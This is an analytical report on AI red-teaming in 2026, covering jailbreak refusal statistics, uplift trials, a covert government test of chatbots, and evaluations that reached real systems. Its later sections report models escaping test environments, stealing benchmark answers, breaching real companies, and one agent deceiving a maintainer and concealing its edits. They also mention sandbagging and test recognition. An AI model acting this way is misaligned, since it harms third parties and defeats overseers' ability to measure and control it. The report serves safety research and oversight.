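Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The later system card gives the results for other fields and the 95% confidence intervals:

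| Jailbreak prompts | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards in the public product, so an 8.5% failure rate does not mean that 8.5% of such attacks would succeed against that product.

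Astra's improvement is real, but the comparison overstates it. AI attackers such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and separate results for that half would be useful.

Astra also did worst in cybersecurity, where it is most dangerous. If trained refusal were the only safeguard, someone drawing prompts at random from that set would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight tries. A real attacker would choose prompts deliberately and reuse whatever worked.

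OpenAI's multi-turn test deals with this better. The attackers hold a conversation, read the replies and change their approach. OpenAI gives them n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This directly measures what happens as an attacker keeps trying, whereas multiplying a single failure rate assumes that attempts are independent. Astra did better than earlier models here too, against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. That is stronger evidence than the results on fixed prompts, although the model was still tested without its other safeguards.

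With the safeguards on, OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added defences against them. One part of this effort used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI does not say how many attempts they made, so outsiders cannot calculate a maximum success rate from this result.

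SecureBio tested a protected version of Astra on biology. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers that slipped through varied widely in risk, so testers would need to read Astra's answers to the remaining 17.1% of requests to judge how dangerous they are.

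### Why a harmful answer is not yet uplift

A model can give a correct, complete and dangerous answer without providing any uplift if the person could have found it elsewhere or can't put it into practice. To measure uplift, researchers need a baseline of similar people who attempt the same task without the model. The US Government Accountability Office's covert test of four chatbots had no such baseline.

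The right baseline depends on the question. A company deciding whether to fix a jailbreak can reasonably ask whether other available models give the same help, because fixing it does little if an attacker can switch to another model. A test of whether AI as a whole has made attacks easier should use a comparison group with no AI. If every company compared its model with its rivals', all of them could truthfully report no uplift while novices became much more capable.

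*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which used such a group. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 76 of them the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

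The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The models' safety classifiers can't explain the result because they were turned off.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. Its success rate at growing cells was 68.8%, against 55.3% for the other group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. A model fitted afterwards to all the results estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

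The participants' experience suggests why the gain was modest. The AI models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the cloning task, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

The trial is better evidence against AI giving novices a very large uplift than against a moderate one, and it does not show that AI gives them none. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and designed the trial to detect a difference of that size. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out two parts of a real project, obtaining materials and setting up a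 laboratory.

Participants also mostly used older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which were more than a year old when OpenAI released Astra. Companies still rely largely on written tests for current models, and the trial suggests that good scores on those tests may not carry over to laboratory work.

OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High in biology depended heavily on how it scored refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper limit, the score rose to 90%. With this adjustment, Astra passed the expert level on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It says laboratory trials might eventually change its mind. Counting refusals as correct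 surely overstates the model's ability, but that is the safer error because someone may find a way past the refusals.

### What a company can do with a finding

One finding about Claude Fable 5 led to most of the possible outcomes within three weeks. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), officials feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, and since Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it suspended access for everyone.

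Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same problems to weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that they found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This would probably put the capability gain at or near zero on the CJS scale. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

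Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a report that had taken its newest product off the market. But comparing Fable with weaker models was the right test, and others can repeat it. The new classifier, added as a repair, also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A company that responded to every minor finding this way would gradually make its model useless to the people who fix security flaws.

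Adding a new classifier is usually faster than retraining the model, which may also affect its other behaviour. For its recent models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the internal activity of GPT-5.6, and then trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

A company can keep a dangerous ability available to some people by restricting access. OpenAI offers approved security workers a version of Astra called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. OpenAI also gives accounts it considers high-risk a model that refuses more than usual. Both measures depend on the company correctly judging who its users are.

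Sometimes a company accepts the risk. OpenAI says it is less worried about a single biological answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with their own specific problems. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating some isolated failures, but it would not justify tolerating the chemist's finding if the same wording also worked on the next twenty questions. Staff should test that before they close the case.

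A report of a finding can also go unanswered. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### Turning findings into automated tests

After fixing a fault, the company needs to check that it doesn't return in the next version. A regression test checks this by rerunning old attacks. OpenAI tried previously known jailbreaks on Astra with safeguards on and found no material regressions. Neither earlier cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench.

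A broader automated evaluation takes more work. The chemist's finding could become one in roughly these steps:

1. The chemist writes down what the model should have done, and what would make an answer harmful.
2. Staff use an AI model to write many variations, with different faults, wordings and languages.
3. The chemist discards variations that no longer make chemical sense.
4. Staff add harmless questions that look similar, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.
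5. An AI judge grades the answers, and specialists check a sample of its grades.

OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3. It expanded the testers' prompts, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it sufficiently. Findings can also lead to tests of a new ability. After red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI built evaluations to test whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another to read.

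These tests become less useful when models improve until nearly all of them pass, or when the answers leak. OpenAI is retiring one biology test partly because some versions of its model worked out how many correct answers each question had from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

### Who can stop a release

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined them later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve had published their policies by the time METR compared them. The policies cover how the companies will evaluate and protect their models, and who is accountable for following the rules.

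Red-teamers at OpenAI supply evidence but do not decide whether a model is released. For Astra, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based partly on that report, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. Those leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue, so a tester who thinks a model is unsafe has to persuade people with strong reasons to release it.

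A company is less likely to make the wrong decision if it sets out in advance which results would stop it from going ahead. OpenAI introduced "blocking" evaluations for Astra, which the model had to pass before staff could use it. But these test whether the model might misbehave on its own, and OpenAI has not announced an equivalent rule for misuse, such as a number of universal jailbreaks that would automatically postpone a launch.

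OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report and sensibly withheld details that could help attackers. But the summary gives only the final decision, so readers can't tell whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

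## A covert government test of four chatbots

In April 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to get four popular chatbots to help them plan terrorist attacks. They did not tell the companies about the test. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which GAO released on 18 November, reports that all four chatbots gave information a real attacker could have used.

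In this test, unlike in most of the campaigns described so far, the company did not choose the testers, the version of the model or what the testers could publish.

### How GAO set up the test

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to look into the malicious use of AI. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people, and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. It then used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

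GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. It ran the experiment only once with each, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. It calls them Platforms A to D in the results, so readers can't tell which chatbot gave which answers. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all available to consumers that spring.

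The investigators then assessed whether the plans would work, without carrying them out. They did their own research, visited proposed sites and interviewed experts, who also advised them on which parts they could check safely. They showed the bomb instructions to the commander of a big-city bomb squad. For safety, GAO modified some of the checks and left some instructions untested, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

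GAO withheld its prompts and its methods of getting past the safeguards, saying only that the techniques were common. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish (Cybernews, *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

### What the investigators got

The investigators set off safeguards on every platform. Both chatbots in the bomb scenario refused at first and later complied, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One chatbot in the grid scenario refused to explain how to get the materials, and then explained it. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

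Even so, the investigators got a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans largely viable, meaning that the information was good enough to help someone plan an attack. It added that the success of a real attack would depend on many other factors. The bomb squad commander said that the explosives would detonate.

The plans also contained mistakes. Some maps were inaccurate, some answers overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date did not match the event it was meant to coincide with. Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some errors while the two bomb plans were "free of hallucinations". But the wrong date was almost certainly in one of the bomb plans, because only they gave exact dates. Walsh was probably referring only to the instructions for the device.

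An attacker could correct most of these mistakes. Anyone can look up the date of a public event or go and see whether there is a barrier. A fault in the explosive would have been much harder for a novice to notice, and the commander found none that would have stopped it from working.

### The companies' objections

GAO printed replies from all four companies and accepted several of their objections outright. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) gives the fullest account of the replies.

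| Objection | Who raised it | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The products have improved since the test | All four companies | Agreed that the test captured one point in time |
| There were too few trials for statistical significance | Anthropic | Agreed |
| The results can't be used to compare platforms | Anthropic | Agreed |
| There was no comparison with people who had no chatbot | Anthropic | Agreed that one would be useful, but said it was outside the scope |
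| It is unclear which details came from ChatGPT | OpenAI | Referred to its description of its methods, and said ChatGPT did supply usable information |
| Most responses were refusals or harmless | One company, unnamed | Said the investigators still got what they were after |

The first objection is true but weak. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling the ChatGPT version "older". The results were published seven months after the test, which is a long time at the current pace of releases. But people were using those versions in April, and the companies had presumably judged their safeguards good enough for the public.

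OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. This is a useful regression test, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would do against the same investigators. They had written those requests in reply to the older model, and would have tried something else if Astra had refused.

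Walsh said that one company's staff had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that roughly a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. The company was probably OpenAI, given that it reviewed 325 responses. OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies, which would be less than 1% of the total.

That record might be good enough for ordinary use, but an attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the answers that help. If OpenAI is right that only three responses broke its rules, much of ChatGPT's contribution to the plan may have come from answers the company considers acceptable individually. A safeguard that checks each answer separately would then miss most of the problem, and making the model refuse those three requests would only partly fix it.

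OpenAI's complaint about where the details came from is harder to dismiss. MeriTalk reports that GAO's investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. Professional investigators can see what a plan is missing. A less capable person with the same transcripts might have been left with disconnected answers. GAO replied, correctly, that ChatGPT supplied usable information, but this does not show how much of the work ChatGPT did.

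Anthropic's point about the missing comparison is the most damaging to one of GAO's claims. On its website, GAO says that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This is a claim about uplift, but GAO had no baseline to support it and told Anthropic that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. The claim may well be right, because AI models are good at gathering scattered material and people searching by hand are slow.

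SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, objected instead that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid US accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones. The result may therefore not apply to Grok's other users. But this is a weak defence, because an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

### What the test can and cannot establish

GAO established that in the spring of 2026, determined people with ordinary accounts could get past the safeguards of all four leading chatbots it tested and obtain real help with planning a violent attack. One success on each platform is enough to show this. The result was not very surprising, since GAO had already noted in December 2025 that researchers claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards a day after its release. The covert test added a complete plan from each platform and an expert check of whether each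 plan would work.

GAO's investigators succeeded in all four attempts. If the four sessions are treated as repeats of one experiment, a success rate below about 47% would produce that result less than 5% of the time, so the investigators were probably not just lucky. But they tried each chatbot only once, and a single success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 100%. One of the four chatbots could therefore be far safer than the others without GAO's results showing it.

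GAO has the same difficulty with other covert tests. *GAO covertly tested 26 requests for service members' records from the Pentagon* (Glenn, 2026) describes a test in which investigators used a fictitious identity to request military personnel records. Officials processed 18 of the requests and improperly released personal information in response to one. GAO called the test "nongeneralizable", meaning that its results can't be used to estimate the Pentagon's overall error rate.

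GAO's success is also weak evidence that its investigators could have got help with a nerve agent. The test covered bombs and attacks on the grid, whereas AI companies have built their strictest safeguards mainly against biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. The result is better evidence that companies have paid less attention to older and simpler kinds of violence, which are also much more common. Anthropic was already advertising for an explosives specialist a few months before the test.

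A real attacker with a plan would still have to buy materials, build something and avoid the police. Homeland Security News Wire argues that the test exposed one weak defence, and that how much this matters depends on the defences behind it, most of which it considers unfinished. This seems right, and it also means that chatbots matter more in a country where the materials are easy to get.

### How to make the test stronger

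The simplest improvement would be to give every platform both scenarios and to repeat each test several times with different people. Five sessions per scenario on each of four platforms would make 40 sessions. At up to 12 hours each, they would take at most 480 hours, or about twelve working weeks for one person. A government body could afford this, though the expert checks would add to the cost. Even then, each platform would have only ten sessions, so a difference between ten successes on one and six on another could still be due to chance.

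GAO could answer Anthropic's main objection by adding a comparison group, though this would cost more. It could give similar people the same scenario and 12 hours, with internet access but no chatbots or AI answers from search engines. Experts would grade all the plans without knowing which group had produced them. If the group without chatbots did nearly as well, GAO's findings would still embarrass the companies but matter much less for public safety.

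GAO could also vary who does the testing. Its investigators are probably better than most would-be attackers at organising complex research, and they can stay calm after many refusals. Government employees with no background in explosives or investigation would represent novices better. Each tester could record whether each detail of the finished plan came from the chatbot, another source or their own knowledge, which would answer OpenAI's question.

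These improvements would add security risks. Forty successful sessions would leave GAO with forty attack plans to protect, some of them corrected by experts, and would teach people with no previous knowledge of bombs something about making them. Harmless stand-in tasks, like those in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, would avoid much of this. But a chatbot may not refuse a harmless task, so a stand-in can measure how much the model helps without testing its safeguards. GAO would probably need both a large trial with harmless tasks to measure uplift and a small covert one with real requests to test the safeguards.

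It should also publish the number of prompts and refusals on each platform and the time of the first harmful answer. Readers would learn a lot from these figures, which would not help an attacker much.

### What an outsider sees, and what the company sees

The great advantage of a covert test is that the company doesn't know it is happening, so staff can't give the testers' accounts special treatment or switch on an unfinished safeguard for the week. The testers face the system as it runs that day, including the company's monitoring and account bans, which are often missing from tests before release.

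This makes GAO's result on enforcement particularly valuable. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, it believed that monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. GAO could observe what happened, though for a different kind of harm. Only one of the four companies suspended an account, and by then the investigators had their plan. A late suspension can still be useful if the company also alerts the police, since a real attacker would need time to prepare, but the attacker would still have the information.

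GAO was also free to publish without any company's approval, whereas OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors have required OpenAI's written approval before publication. However, GAO's report makes no recommendations. According to FedScoop, Walsh explained that GAO normally makes recommendations to government agencies, and this was a review of private companies' products.

A company's own testers can learn things that outsiders can't. They can use a helpful-only version of a model to measure what information it can provide, and see which layer of safeguards blocked a request. They can also test a model before anyone else has it, while the company can still hold it back. Developers told GAO for a 2024 assessment that they employ experts from many fields to look for risks. Several of them can work on the same model for weeks.

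The companies also have the logs. GAO never learned why messages disappeared from its chats, but the companies could presumably have found the reason. They could also check whether their monitoring had flagged the investigators' accounts and nobody acted on it, which would be a different fault from failing to detect them.

So each side needs the other's records to fix anything. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked. In an October letter quoted by Scripps News, Anthropic was still asking for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results. Without such detail, a company may know that its chatbot failed but not which safeguard to fix.

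## What red-teaming has found and what it misses

A finding is most useful when the company learns enough to repair the fault. After testers noticed GPT-4o imitating users' voices, OpenAI limited the model to a few approved voices and added a classifier that blocks speech in any other. OpenAI didn't need to estimate how likely fraudsters were to exploit the fault, because the repair barely affected honest users.

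### Findings that led to repairs

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for the user, took more ingenuity. OpenAI reports that CAISI found two flaws that could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control that computer remotely and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time.

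A penetration tester working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a jailbreaker might never have found them. CAISI's team had expertise in both software security and AI agents, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for flaws.

UK AISI's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards led the company to change its product and its enforcement of bans, and to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also used universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found to measure and improve its monitoring. Some of the most useful findings were configuration faults that had little to do with biology. UK AISI found them by testing the whole product, and they let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. More training would not fix these faults, because the classifiers never see the material.

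OpenAI reports more than 5,000 further hours of testing in three campaigns against the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It used biologists with doctorates to test ChatGPT Agent. This is a serious effort, but hours are a poor measure of coverage because a hundred people can each spend fifty hours on much the same idea.

Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude or OpenAI's o3 to go along with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, so they made few errors but often gave no help. A competitor makes a good outside tester because it knows how to test models and has no reason to play down the faults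 it finds. But it has a commercial reason to publicise them, so its methods need checking as well as its scores.

### What a clean result leaves open

A campaign that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Even if 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, assuming future attacks resemble the tests. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that no amount of testing can guarantee that a language model is safe.

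In ordinary software, each yes-or-no decision can double the number of routes through a program, so thirty decisions can allow more than a billion routes, and testers can try only a sample. To infer how reliable the whole program is from that sample, they have to make assumptions about how faults are spread over the routes they didn't try. The same problem arises when testers try to predict a language model's future answers from a sample of its past ones.

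This rules out a guarantee, but the tests are still useful. Companies learn a great deal from testing ordinary software, even though they can't test it completely. The gaps in testing are dangerous because attackers look for them, whereas most users ask for roughly the kinds of thing that testers tried.

Spelda and Stritecky add that the problem is worse for a poisoned model, which somebody has tampered with during training so that it misbehaves in particular circumstances. If the trigger is a secret phrase, red-teamers who don't know it could test the model for months and see nothing wrong.

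Results also go out of date. All four companies responded to GAO's covert test by pointing out that their products had improved since the spring. Good results can become outdated too, because a later version of a model may fail a test that an earlier one passed.

Safeguards can stop working even when the model stays the same. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company then raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". The classifiers' test results, however good, did not apply to conversations the classifiers did not screen. A company could catch this kind of failure by sending a few known bad requests through the live product every day, which costs far less than hiring a virologist.

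### Languages and fields that nobody tested

An unpublished US government exercise shows that an AI system's safeguards can depend on the language of a request. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's open model Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, or in Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, Indian languages with more than 200 million speakers between them.

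The number 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. The participants also attacked very different products, including a video avatar generator and a security system, so the total doesn't measure how safe any one of them was. But the result in four languages is a clear warning to companies that test their refusals mainly in English.

NIST never published the report. According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED story, several people said officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the motive remains uncertain. Company representatives at the exercise could take the findings back to their employers, but without the report, other developers had no way to check whether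 their own models had the same faults. Other users of NIST's risk framework would also have benefited from knowing that participants found some of its categories too vague to use.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research finding that most testing is still limited to English and that most red-teamers on company staff know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics. One exception is GPT-4o, for which OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them. Even a group that size leaves gaps, because the company needs testers who know both a language and a field. Ten fields and twenty languages make 200 combinations, and few companies will find a chemist who can judge an answer in Telugu. Machine translation can fill some of the gaps if a native speaker checks that the translated request still sounds like something a person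 would write.

Majumdar and colleagues also object that most campaigns concentrate on the model and neglect the product and the people around it. The configuration faults that UK AISI found support their objection, as does the research they cite on insiders, a risk that most AI experts overlook. For example, a chemist who tests a model only through its chat window will not discover that an employee could switch off a classifier.

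### Answers that experts struggle to judge

Hiring a wider range of testers doesn't help if nobody can tell whether an answer is right. SecureBio's reviewers faced this problem when one of GPT-6 Astra's answers about evading biosecurity screening earned full marks but might not have worked in practice. Fixed tests also become less useful when models reach the top of the scale. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

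Companies increasingly use AI to review what people can't. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November 2026 Anthropic recommended checking AI graders against human experts. That is good advice as long as the experts are reliable. But when an expert and an AI disagree about an answer at the edge of the expert's knowledge, the company can't assume that the expert is right.

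Testers can check an exploit by running it, but there may be no safe experiment to show whether a new nerve agent would work. Reviewers then have to argue over whether the chemistry is plausible, and they may struggle to rebut a model that writes more persuasively than they do.

### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A model might refuse a poisoning question from the chemist posing as a novice because the persona sounds invented, and then answer the same question from a real novice. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

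Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its August risk report, that models might be more aware of tests than the company believes and might have stronger hidden abilities. Testers can make their requests more realistic, for instance by basing them on how real customers write. But realism is hard to check, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

In 2026 the opposite mistake caused trouble too. Models in simulated exercises reached real organisations and often treated them as part of the exercise.

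### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the usual classifiers to see the most the models could do. The models worked in an isolated environment, where they could install software packages only through an internal program that fetched them.

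The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to move through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, broke in with stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, and took solutions from its production database. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion lasted a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to the prototype, which the company had never intended to release.

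The test also failed as a measurement, because a score a model gets by stealing the answers doesn't measure its ability to do the tasks. But it showed, much more convincingly than the benchmark could have, that the models were able to break into a well-defended company.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises run by Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) dates the earliest break-in to April. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details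 models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

| Model | How it came to attack a real organisation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally broke its intended target, tried eight times to leave the task, and then found another machine online | Took administrator access, collected credentials and viewed one person's information |
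| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain | Took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional document told new employees to install a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company |
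| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets online | Broke into one organisation, then stopped when it realised the system was real |

In the Opus 4.7 case, the model went on attacking after concluding that the system was probably real. The early Opus 4.6 seems to have been more confused. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that its target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 79% of the time that somebody had built the target for the exercise. Otherwise it answered that the target was a real machine but still part of the exercise. These answers are fairly weak evidence, because a model's later explanation may not match what caused its behaviour.

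Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious. This is reassuring, but the fault had existed for at least six months before another company's accident prompted Anthropic to look for it.

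Irregular's environment also let an OpenAI model onto the internet, where it attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) says the model exploited a basic weakness and then found and used credentials for the site.

UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had the companies' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

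In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

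UK AISI discovered all this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It contained the incident within about an hour and has found no resulting external harm. But the actions had begun three days earlier, and the institute had no dedicated monitoring of the exercise as it ran. It also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

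The exercise had other faults. Some prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond it, and nobody had told them how they could use the internet. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so poor design is only part of the explanation.

The test conditions that reveal the most a model can do also make an accident more likely. UK AISI is adding finer controls on network access, as well as monitoring that can block actions during a test. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. Both responses are sensible, but a model may do worse at hacking without the internet. If a company reports a lower score after removing access, it should explain that the test conditions have changed.

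### What misuse tests reveal about a model's own aims

Misuse testers look for what a malicious person could get from a model, but nobody in these incidents asked Mythos 5 to deceive a software maintainer. A model could refuse every question about weapons and still deceive someone to finish a task, so a good score against jailbreaks is little evidence of how it will behave when its user means no harm.

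Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. As thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, criticised Anthropic for a letter to Congress that called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim the company later walked back. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation is better, because the misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not why Opus 4.7 continued after concluding that its target was probably real.

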